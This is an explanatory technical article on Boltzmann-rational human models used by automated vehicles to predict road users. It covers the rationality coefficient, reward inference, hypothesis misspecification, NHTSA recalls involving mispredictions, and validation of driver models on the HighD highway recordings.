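# Misspecified human models and confidence-aware prediction of road users

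## Boltzmann models of road users and the planners that use them

Confidence-aware prediction is a group of methods for automated vehicles that drive among people. The vehicle's software forecasts what nearby road users (drivers, cyclists and pedestrians) will do next, compares the forecasts with what they do, and gives the forecasts less weight when they fit badly. The forecasts come from a human model, a rule that assigns probabilities to a road user's next actions. Many such models assume that people approximately maximize a reward that the vehicle's designers have written down or estimated from data. This assumption is convenient and often roughly right, but when it fails, the vehicle may steer into a space that a person is about to enter, because the model assigned that movement a very low probability.

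Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, sorted 200 driver models by task. Some estimate where the surrounding vehicles are. Others estimate what drivers intend, traits such as skill and fatigue, or where each vehicle will be a few seconds later. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's own path, uses such estimates in a loop. Sensors measure where a road user is, and the change since the last measurement shows which action the road user took. The human model then gives probabilities for the next action. Applying the model repeatedly, from each position the road user could reach, gives an occupancy prediction, which is the probability that the road user is at each position at each future time. The planner looks for a path that makes progress with little risk of collision, the vehicle drives the first short stretch of it, and the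 loop starts over. The loop has to run fast. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, reached 125 predictions a second by running the computation in parallel on a graphics processor.

### From reward to probability

The state x describes the situation at one moment, usually through positions, speeds and headings. An action u is what the road user does in the next short interval, such as braking or stepping to the left. The reward r(x, u) scores that single step. The action value Q(x, u) is this reward plus the highest total reward the road user can collect from the resulting state onward.

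Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a very simple case, a person walking to a known goal g whose reward is minus the distance walked. The action value is then

Q(x, u) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖,

the length of the next step plus the straight-line distance that remains, with a minus sign. For someone 5 m from the goal, a 1 m step toward it has Q = −1 − 4 = −5. A step sideways has about −6.1 and a step backwards −7. Standing still also has −5, since this reward charges for distance and not for time. Small decisions of this kind by the designer shape every forecast that follows.

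If people always took the action with the highest Q, prediction would only require finding the maximum. They do not, and so the model spreads probability over all the actions:

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)), where the sum runs over every available action u′.

This is the Boltzmann formula, and researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the person favors high-value actions.

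Two arguments lead to the formula. One starts from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent form, in which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If every option also has some chance of being chosen, Luce's theorem gives each of them a positive weight v, and its probability is v divided by the sum of all the weights. Setting v = exp(βQ) keeps the weights positive even where Q is negative, and it makes the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values: P(a)/P(b) = exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))).

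The other argument starts from the premise that we know only the average value that road users achieve. Many probability distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p ln p, because it assumes the least beyond that average. With a Lagrange multiplier β for the fixed average and another, μ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, the maximum satisfies −ln p(u) − 1 + βQ(u) + μ = 0, so p(u) is proportional to exp(βQ(u)). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) brought this principle to driver modeling, but applied it to whole routes rather than single actions.

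Luce's axiom is also a weak point of the Boltzmann model. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) showed people equally short routes around an obstacle. With one route on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. A separate group saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the first. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share choosing the left would drop to 23%, but 41% still chose it. Listing several similar options can therefore shift the model's forecast even when the road user's preferences are the same.

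### What β does at a crossroads

Suppose an automated vehicle is waiting to turn left at a crossroads where traffic keeps to the right. An oncoming car can turn right into the same side road, go straight or stop. The side road has two lanes leading away from the junction, so the car stays clear of the automated vehicle if it turns right but crosses its path if it goes straight. In the human model, the driver's goal is to enter the side road. The illustrative Q-values are 0 for turning right, −2 for going straight and −4 for stopping.

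At β = 1 the three weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. Their sum is about 1.154, and division by it gives the probabilities. Other values of β give very different forecasts from the same three values of Q:

| β | Turn right (Q = 0) | Go straight (Q = −2) | Stop (Q = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

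As β approaches zero, every action becomes equally likely regardless of its value. As β grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action. The change is exponential. At β = 1 the model predicts that the car will go straight in roughly one encounter out of eight or nine, and at β = 5 in one out of 22,000. A planner that tolerates a 1% risk would wait in the first case and turn in the second.

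Physicists use the same formula to describe how particles spread over energy levels, with inverse temperature in place of β. A low β thus corresponds to a high temperature and to behavior that looks random.

The coefficient β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of Q, because the formula uses only their product. Doubling every Q has the same effect as doubling β, so β = 1 in one study may not be equivalent to β = 1 in another. Some models omit β. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), the size of the reward weights has the same effect, and larger weights describe a more deterministic driver.

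The name "rationality coefficient" suggests that β is a trait of the person, and it can be fitted that way. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) fits it to recorded turns across oncoming traffic. For one of the two vehicles, the fitted rationality rose as the vehicle neared the point where the paths cross. For the other, it peaked 12 m from that point. Drivers may choose more carefully at some distances than at others, but it is just as possible that the assumed payoffs describe some parts of the maneuver better than others. The fitted values alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Fisac and colleagues prefer to read β as model confidence, a measure of how well the model explains what the vehicle observes. On that reading, a low β does not imply that the driver is irrational, because the driver may have a good reason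 that the model leaves out.

### Where the reward comes from

Designers can write the reward by hand, as in the walking example, but for driving they more often choose features and learn a weight for each. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical set: closeness to other cars, closeness to the lane edges, forward progress, harsh acceleration or steering, and leaving the road. The reward is the weighted sum r = θ·φ(x, u), where φ is the vector of features and θ the vector of weights.

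Inverse reinforcement learning recovers θ from recorded behavior. In the maximum entropy version, the algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. It adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference between the feature totals in the data and those the model predicts, so the search ends when the two agree. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A fitted model should produce the same mileage and number of bridges, on average, for the same trips. This agreement does not identify the driver's true motives, because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behavior (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

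A learned reward can also capture how a road user responds to the vehicle. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, learned a human driver's reward and used it in the car's planning. The car then merged in front of people to make them slow down, or backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. The optimization produced these behaviors without anyone programming them, because the predicted human action depended on the car's plan. Fisac and colleagues made the more cautious assumption that the person does not react to the robot.

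Reward models are appealing partly because they need little data. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, were enough to describe a route. Because the model learns how drivers value kinds of road rather than particular streets, it can predict routes in places where a driver has never been. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to pedestrians, with a learned cost function that generalizes to entirely different environments. When the reward was just progress toward a goal, Lu and colleagues needed no earlier trajectories, only a list of places where people might be heading.

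The main alternative to a reward-based model is a black-box model, such as a neural network that maps the situation straight to a predicted movement. Swamy and colleagues compared the two in a simulated merging task. The black-box model needed about ten times as much data, and it matched the reward-based model only after the researchers supplied examples from the ideal driving policy. The test favored the reward-based model somewhat, since the simulated driver followed exactly the assumptions built into it. In further tests the researchers broke those assumptions, for instance with a driver who had blind spots or who wanted to stay ahead of the robot car. The reward-based model still did well, partly because its wrong predictions happened to offset the planner's short horizon. The researchers expect black-box models to perform better on average once there is enough data of the right kind.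 Some larger learned systems also use reward inference. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes a trajectory predictor built on a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network. The predictor also infers a reward parameter for each surrounding vehicle and updates it as new data arrive.

### Hypotheses, belief and misspecification

A planner rarely knows which goal or which weights apply to the person in front of it. Designers therefore supply a hypothesis space, the set of all the goals, reward weights and β values that the planner considers possible. In the running example of Lu and colleagues, a shopper in a grocery store may be heading for any of the listed items with β equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, and each pairing of an item with a β is one hypothesis. The planner's belief b assigns a probability to each hypothesis h. After each observed action u, Bayes' rule updates it:

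b_new(h) = P(u | x, h) b(h) / Σ P(u | x, h′) b(h′), where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′.

Hypotheses that gave the observed action a high probability become more likely, and the others become less likely. The same rule applies to β and to goals.

To see it at work, we can add a second hypothesis to the crossroads example: the driver wants to go straight, with Q = 0 for going straight, −2 for turning right and −4 for stopping. With β = 1, the belief starts at one half for each goal. If the car goes straight, which had probability 0.12 under the first hypothesis and 0.87 under the second, the belief in the second rises to 0.88. If the car stops instead, the belief stays at one half for each goal, because stopping had probability 0.016 under both hypotheses and this common factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The belief over goals therefore doesn't reflect how unlikely the action was under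 both hypotheses.

The driver may have seen a child near the curb or be dropping off a passenger. If neither of the modeled goals describes what the driver is doing, the hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the road user's real behavior. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) attributes the problem to ordinary inference, which tries to identify the correct hypothesis without testing whether any of them is correct. More observations alone do not fix this, because the belief may settle firmly on the least bad hypothesis. A larger hypothesis space helps, but no designer can list every reason a person might have for slowing down.

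### Between full trust and the worst case

One simple way to plan with such a model is to fix β at a high value and treat the forecast as certain. At the crossroads with β = 5, the vehicle turns left at once, which works well as long as the oncoming driver wants the side road. The opposite approach ignores probabilities and keeps the vehicle clear of the forward reachable set, which contains every state that the road user could physically reach in the available time. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, call the resulting predictions overly conservative and add that they typically make no use of observed behavior. Since the oncoming car can always go straight, the vehicle has to wait until that car has stopped or passed, which could take a long time in steady traffic.

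Most confidence-aware methods lie between these two policies. Lowering β makes a planner more cautious, but even β = 0 does not guard against the worst case. At the crossroads, it still gives the dangerous action only a one in three chance. Over many steps, the prediction falls further short of the worst case because random steps largely cancel out. A pedestrian who picks a new direction at random every second will probably still be near the starting point after ten seconds, so the prediction gives very little probability to the far side of the road, even though the pedestrian could reach it by walking straight across.

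## How a wrong human model misleads a planner

A human model fails when it leaves out something that affects what the road user does. It may omit a goal, something the person can see, how they weigh outcomes, actions they could take, or their reaction to the automated vehicle.

### What the model can leave out

The simplest case is a model that omits the driver's actual goal. Suppose a taxi driver on a main road slows before a junction to look for a passenger. If the model includes only the goals of turning right and going straight, slowing fits the turn better, so an automated vehicle waiting in the side road may pull out. The two could collide if the driver finds no passenger and carries straight on.

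A model can also have the right goal for a person but lack an obstacle that the person has seen. For example, a cyclist may swing out around a pothole or an opening car door that the vehicle's sensors have not detected. The model assigns the detour a low probability because, without the obstacle, it only makes the trip longer.

Some people know the facts included in the model but choose by a different rule. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes several such rules as changes to the equation for an action's value. The standard equation adds the immediate reward to γ times the value of the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and a short-sighted person has a low γ.

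For example, a driver stuck behind a truck gets an immediate reward of 2 for overtaking, but a penalty of 5 three steps later, when an oncoming car forces the driver back into the lane. Staying behind the truck is worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, overtaking is worth 2 − 0.95³ × 5 ≈ −2.3, and with γ = 0.5 it is worth about +1.4. If the planner assumes γ = 0.95 and β = 5, it gives overtaking a probability of about 1 in 92,000. A driver with γ = 0.5 and the same β overtakes 99.9% of the time.

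A wrong assumption about a person's attitude to risk can mislead a planner just as much. Chan and colleagues modeled optimism by raising the probability that the person assigns to good outcomes, such as a gap in traffic staying open. They modeled loss aversion by replacing a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss with −c·log(1 + |r|), so that a large c makes losses dominate. A loss-averse driver at a roundabout may wait for a much longer gap than the planner's model predicts, and the planner's vehicle may hit the car from behind if it has already started to follow.

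The model can also contain the wrong set of actions. If it leaves out U-turns across a solid line, it gives that maneuver zero probability, however clearly the driver prepares for it. It can also include an action that the person cannot take. For example, a planner preparing to merge may predict that the driver alongside will move over, even though a car on that driver's other side leaves no room.

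Lastly, people react to the vehicle. A driver who sees its turn signal may speed up to close the gap, which a model that ignores reactions cannot predict. Assuming that drivers will react is also risky, because a driver who has not noticed the vehicle will not make room for it.

### Growing certainty in a false goal

Under Bayesian updating, a bad hypothesis loses probability only to other hypotheses in the space, so a wrong goal can become highly probable when the true one is missing. Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross the road to meet a friend, but the planner considers only two goals, a bus stop (A) and a shop (B), both on the near sidewalk. If each observed step is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely under A as under B, ten steps multiply the odds of A by e^5 ≈ 148. Starting from even odds, the probability of A reaches 99.3%.

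Yet A may fit the steps very badly. Suppose the pedestrian has nine possible actions, eight directions and standing still, and each observed step had probability 0.05 under A and 0.03 under B. A person choosing at random would take each action with probability of about 0.11. Over ten steps, the observations are about 2,900 times more likely under random choice than under A, but with β fixed at a high value, the hypothesis space contains nothing like random choice.

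The general rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when p and q agree and grows when q gives little probability to actions that are common under p. If the person's actions are independent draws from p, the log odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B grow on average by D(p‖B) − D(p‖A) per step. Because only this difference matters, the belief converges on the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, even if both divergences are very large and nearly equal.

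A high β makes the belief settle on one goal faster. When the sums in the Boltzmann formula's denominator are about equal for the two goals, the log odds are proportional to β. If each step multiplies the odds by e^0.5 at β = 1, ten steps from even odds give 148 to 1. The same steps give only 1.6 to 1 at β = 0.1, but about 485 million to 1 at β = 4. A high β also narrows the forecast for each goal, so the planner is left with one goal and almost one path. Recovery is slow because, at odds of 148 to 1, ten equally strong steps in favor of the other goal only bring the belief back to even. That takes five seconds if a step lasts half a second. Adding more wrong goals does not help, so later methods check how well the best hypothesis fits, in addition to identifying it.

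### How wrong the inferred reward can be

No human model is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward that a planner infers with it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about maximum likelihood inference, which picks the reward weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable.

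The discouraging result holds for any problem with continuous actions, any recorded dataset and any assumed model. For any chosen amount, however small, a possible human exists whose behavior differs from the model by less than that amount in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred weights are badly wrong. The squared error in those weights is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate weight vectors.

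Hong and colleagues give an example in which a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred θ. A person picks one number between 0 and 1, and the data contain only that choice. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that if θ is below 0.001, the probability density is a billion times higher in a tiny window around the recorded choice. The window can be so narrow that the true and assumed distributions hardly differ overall. Because the recorded choice lies inside the window, the correct inference is that θ is below 0.001, but the assumed model lacks this spike in density and can give a very different value. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real bias would coincide with the recorded actions in this way.

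The encouraging result rules out such spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, for the real person and for the model. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a reward weight rises, raising the weight further cannot make it attractive again. The expected squared error then satisfies

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(true policy ‖ assumed policy)],

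where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, the average on the right is over the states that the person visits, and c > 0 measures the concavity. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The proof also assumes that the data identify a single best θ, which driving data often do not.

The bound guarantees less for a planner with a high β. In a one-step Boltzmann model with a single feature, c is at most β² times the variance of that feature across the predicted actions. When one action is clearly best, that variance falls exponentially as β rises, so c approaches zero and the bound allows almost any error. The accompanying bound for short-sightedness is also loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9, it allows a divergence of up to 900, which is too large to be useful.

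In simulations, none of which involved traffic, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. They used three grid worlds with a goal, a nearer but smaller reward, and lava that traps the walker. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the simulated people either underestimated this randomness or were short-sighted. The result was the same in the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. The researchers then collected games from 10 people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the assumed model moved closer to this policy.

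Chan and colleagues studied larger errors in the human model. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards, and simulated people with different biases. Inference worked well when the robot assumed the correct bias. When it instead assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, the result could be worse than keeping the initial belief. This is compatible with the linear bound because a high-β model assigns very low probabilities to a biased person's actions, which makes the divergence large.

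Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality also did great harm in a simulated driving task in which a car merged between two slower cars. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the robot had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. In many of the random problems, though, an inexact model still beat the Boltzmann assumption, whether the assumed bias was the right kind with the wrong strength or the wrong form of short-sightedness.

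Errors about which actions are available to a person have different effects again. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, gave simulated people and a robot different lists of paths through four grid worlds. Each person chose the best path on their own list, and the robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from the robot's list. Regret is the reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of one made with the person's list.

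| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who had the best path | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Both | 0.04 |
| Too long | Both | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Both | −0.001 |
| Too long | Robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Partly different | Robot's list only | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These occur when the person's choice is the worst path on the robot's list. The true reward then makes that choice look least likely, so the robot infers a reward close to the opposite of the true one. In one example, a person with only two bad paths to choose from took the one with slightly less lava, and the robot inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths.

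The equivalent on the road is a cyclist who rides among the cars because a van blocks the cycle lane. If the planner still lists the cycle lane as an option, it infers that the cyclist prefers traffic. Freedman and colleagues suggest making the assumed list of options too long rather than too short, since a short list also tended to make the robot overconfident. That is reasonable advice, but a longer list does not help the planner detect that the van is blocking the lane.

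### From a wrong reward to a wrong forecast

An automated vehicle only needs to know where another driver will go, and it can sometimes predict that correctly while being wrong about what the driver wants. In the merging task, a driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. The maneuver therefore gave almost no evidence about the weight, and even with the correct model, the inference typically assigned the true weight a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess among four. But a planner could have predicted the maneuver without knowing the weight, since it was much the same for all four. Drivers who planned only 3 steps ahead gave more evidence about their weight on speed. Those with a high weight went off the road to overtake, and the probability of the true weight rose to about 50%.

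A planner can predict the wrong motion from a correct or nearly correct model of a driver's reward, which is more dangerous than predicting the right motion from a wrong one. For example, it may have the driver's goal and reward weights exactly right but not account for a parked truck that hides a pedestrian from the driver. A small error in the reward is also enough to change the forecast when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose going first is worth 0.2 more than yielding. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 5 then goes first with probability 0.73, but a planner whose inferred weights put going first 0.2 below yielding predicts a probability of 0.27.

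For this reason, the results above do not translate directly into collision risk. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward weights, but explain that they cannot similarly bound performance without knowing where the reward will be used, because some environments amplify small errors. The regret in the grid worlds measures how much worse a robot does when it adopts the inferred reward as its own goal, as a household robot might. A vehicle uses the reward only to forecast another road user's motion, and tests on recorded traffic can check those forecasts.

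### Looking further ahead with a biased forecast

A wrong forecast does more damage the longer the planner relies on it. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, analyzed one automated vehicle and one human driver whose decisions are short-sighted and noisy. The vehicle plans L steps ahead using predicted human actions, and then relies on a rough estimate of the value of everything after that. The prediction errors have an average μ, which is the bias, and a random spread σ. For general, non-linear motion, the vehicle's expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

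γ^L μ_v + Σ γ^l (V_max + l·R_max) √E(l), with the sum running from l = 1 to L.

Here μ_v is the average error of the rough estimate, V_max is the largest possible total value, and R_max is the largest possible single reward. E(l) measures how far the predicted state has drifted from the real one after l steps. Misspecification produces bias, which does not cancel out as random errors partly do. The part of √E(l) from bias therefore grows in proportion to l(l + 1)/2, while the part from random errors grows only with the square root of that. From the first step to the tenth, bias alone makes the drift 55 times as large, and random errors alone make it about 7 times as large.

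Looking further ahead shrinks the first term, because the rough estimate matters less, but it adds another term to the sum. One more step lowers the bound only if (1 − γ)μ_v is greater than γ(V_max + (L + 1)R_max)√E(L + 1). The right side grows with L, so past some point a longer plan raises the bound. Wang and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a stand-in for a goal too hard eventually harms the goal. Here the stand-in is performance against the predicted driver.

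In the paper's numerical results, halving the prediction bias from 0.4 to 0.2 cut the regret from about 4,000 to 1,800. That is a 55% reduction, although the paper describes it as 30%. Halving the initial error in the value estimate changed the regret only from 51.41 to 51.38. The paper concludes that improving the predictions helps far more than improving the value estimate. But the regret started at very different levels in the two comparisons, which suggests that they used different settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The argument for choosing the planning horizon to suit the quality of the predictions is stronger, because it follows from how the bias accumulates.

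### Recalls of deployed vehicles

Wrong predictions have also caused crashes on public roads. Several safety defect reports that manufacturers filed with the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe a wrong forecast of another vehicle. They do not show that any of the companies used a Boltzmann model.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers the recall of 80 systems after a crash on June 3, 2022. A robotaxi was turning left across oncoming traffic as a car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The car went straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear. The police put most of the fault on the car's driver, and Cruise argued that braking had avoided a worse frontal collision.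 The case resembles a missing goal, because the lane suggested a right turn but the driver intended to go straight. It also shows that braking is not always safe when the prediction is wrong.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which covers 300 systems, describes an error that had little to do with motives. An articulated bus pulled out in front of a robotaxi, and the bus's rear section hid its front section from view. The bus slowed, but the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and would take the rear with it. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*, which calls the bus's behavior "reasonable and predictable".

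In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covering 444 vehicles, describes both collisions as minor and the configuration as exceptionally rare. A model that predicts a vehicle's path from its driver's goal or reward does not fit a towed pickup, because nobody is driving it. The second crash shows how a fleet with shared software can repeat an error before anyone corrects it.

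Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how misplaced confidence can mislead a planner. When a car creeps out of a driveway toward the road and then stops, a Zoox vehicle traveling above 40 mph might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the Zoox vehicle's lane, and plan a path that leaves too little time to avoid a collision. An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, and no one was injured. Zoox updated the software within ten days and recalled 270 vehicles.

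The 2026 recalls are less clearly about prediction. In August, Avride recalled 223 systems that might change lanes or merge without yielding, after an investigation into 21 incidents. In its problem description, NHTSA (2026) does not attribute this behavior to a wrong forecast. Waymo's two November recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. They concerned closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026).

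These cases should be weighed against the distance that such vehicles drive. Waymo compares its driverless miles with human driving and reports far fewer injury crashes. The comparisons are the company's own and include crashes of every kind, so they give no separate rate for crashes caused by wrong predictions. Cruise reported a single incident of the 2022 type in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

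## Checking a driver model against recorded traffic

Designers can find some of these errors before a vehicle drives by comparing the human model with recordings of real traffic. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argue in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* that designers rarely make this check. Researchers had demonstrated interaction-aware planners, which anticipate other drivers' responses, only in simplified simulations. In some, unvalidated models controlled the simulated drivers, and in others, participants steered a car seen from above, as in a video game, with no danger or sense of motion.

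Driver models still need to be checked against recordings, even with better simulators. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded paths. The rules reproduce overall traffic patterns but capture the variation between individual drivers poorly, and a human model has to predict that variation.

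### Maneuvers first, then margins

Siebinga and colleagues propose a check with three steps. Designers first choose recordings and comparable scenes. Drone footage is better than footage from cameras inside the car, because people who know they are being recorded may drive differently. The scenes should be of one type, such as all lane changes or all left turns across traffic. Picking them by hand, or keeping only cars above a certain speed, would remove the variation that the test needs.

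The second step tests which maneuver the model chooses. Designers place the model in each scene, let it drive, and use simple rules to sort the result into one of several categories. The categories must include outcomes that never occur in the recordings, such as collisions.

The third step tests how the model carried out its maneuver, using only the scenes in which that maneuver was plausible. Two common measures from research on human driving are the time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed, and the time to collision, which is the same distance divided by the difference in speed. A car driving at 30 m/s, 30 m behind a truck at 24 m/s, has a time gap of 1 second and a time to collision of 5 seconds.

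The average distance between the predicted and the recorded path can hide a predicted crash. Suppose two cars drive side by side for five seconds with a 1 m gap between them. One model predicts the right-hand car's path perfectly, except that for one second it puts the car 1.1 m too far to the left. The average error is only 0.22 m, but the predicted position overlaps the other car. Another model puts the right-hand car 2 m behind its true position throughout. It predicts no collision, but its average error is about nine times as large.

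### The HighD case study

Siebinga and colleagues applied their check to a replica of the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner, using HighD, a set of drone videos of German highways. The model's reward had four terms: keeping to a desired speed, staying near the center of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. None of these terms covers the German rule that drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, so the researchers tested only lane changes to the left.

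They found 5,581 of these and tried to fit a separate set of reward weights to each. The fit succeeded for 3,279 and failed for 2,302 (41%). In nearly all the failures, the algorithm seemed to be moving toward weights that rewarded the driver for deviating from the desired speed, which they had set to the highest speed recorded for that car. The high failure rate is a sign that the reward describes these drivers badly.

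The researchers then tested each model in the scene it was fitted to. Every recorded driver had changed lanes there without a crash. The models changed lanes in 40.2% of runs, collided in 26.7%, followed the car ahead in 18.1% and left the road in 15.0%. A run with both a lane change and a collision counted as a collision.

Even the model's successful lane changes were tighter than the real ones. When crossing into the next lane, the model had an average time gap of 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the drivers. Its average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the drivers, which corresponds to about 2 seconds and 5 seconds. The standardized differences were small (0.23 and 0.30), so the two groups overlapped considerably. When the model stayed in its lane, it tailgated, whereas people's distance to the car ahead varied around a preferred value.

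Siebinga and colleagues looked at individual scenes and found two main causes, one of which was that the reward could not explain some maneuvers, whatever its weights. For example, a driver may join a slow, crowded left lane to pass a truck much farther ahead, but the model included only the immediate penalty for moving closer to other cars.

The other cause was the fitting itself. The collision term penalized closeness within a zone of fixed size around each vehicle, and the algorithm could adjust only the term's weight. Many real drivers entered that zone while changing lanes, so the algorithm could match their behavior only by giving the term a low weight. With that weight, the model stayed in its lane, because the reward still penalized changing lanes, and drove into the car ahead. The researchers suggest replacing distance with time to collision in the reward, because changing the zone's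 size or shape would not solve the problem.

The test favored the model by running it in its own training scene and giving it the future path of every neighboring vehicle. But the model was limited by planning only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. A car at the recorded average speed travels 6 m in that time, and most of the benefit of a lane change comes later. Another limitation was that each set of weights came from a single lane change, although the researchers expect that more data would help only slightly.

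The model also always took the action with the highest reward. The fitting method allows for imperfect drivers, but the predictions included no Boltzmann noise, so each scene produced one path and no probabilities. With noise, the same weights might have given the real lane change a substantial probability even where the best-scoring path ended in a crash. The 40.2% is therefore strong evidence against this model as tested, but weaker evidence against reward-based models in general. The study also did not connect the model to a planner, so its results don't show how dangerous the errors would be. Some would lead a vehicle to accelerate into a space that another driver is about to enter, while others would make it keep too far back from drivers who are less aggressive than predicted.

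### Fitting β to recordings

The same recordings can supply a value for β. With a fixed reward, the usual method is maximum likelihood again, this time over β instead of the reward weights. The logarithm of the recorded actions' probability is

L(β) = Σ [βQ(x, u) − ln Σ exp(βQ(x, u′))],

where the outer sum runs over the recorded actions u and the inner one over all actions u′ that were available at the time. The slope of L is the total Q of the recorded actions minus the total that the model expects at that β. If the drivers did better than the model expects, β should go up, and if they did worse, it should go down. The slope never rises as β grows, so the search cannot get stuck at a false peak.

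In the crossroads example, turning right, going straight and stopping had Q-values of 0, −2 and −4. Suppose that of 100 recorded drivers heading for the side road, 80 turned right, 15 went straight and 5 stopped. Their average Q-value is −0.5. The model gives the same average at β ≈ 0.76, where it predicts that 79% turn right, 17% go straight and 4% stop.

If all 100 had turned right, L would keep rising with β, so the fit would never settle on a value. The predicted probability of a right turn would approach 1, even though 100 right turns in a row are compatible with about 3% of drivers doing something else. Designers therefore need an upper limit on β, or enough data to include the exceptions.

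This fit works because the designer has fixed Q. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and Q, so an algorithm that also learns the reward weights θ can find only the product βθ. In the example, Q-values of 0, −1 and −2 would give β ≈ 1.51 and the same forecasts. More recordings do not help to tell a careful driver with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake, because both behave the same way.

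The usual solution is to fix the size of the reward by convention, such as by requiring θ to have length 1. If the fit produces combined weights w = βθ, then β = ‖w‖ and θ = w/‖w‖. For example, combined weights of 3 and −4 on two features give β = 5 and θ = (0.6, −0.8). Measuring one feature in feet instead of meters divides its weight by 3.28, which changes both β and θ. This is a reason to put all features on a common scale first.

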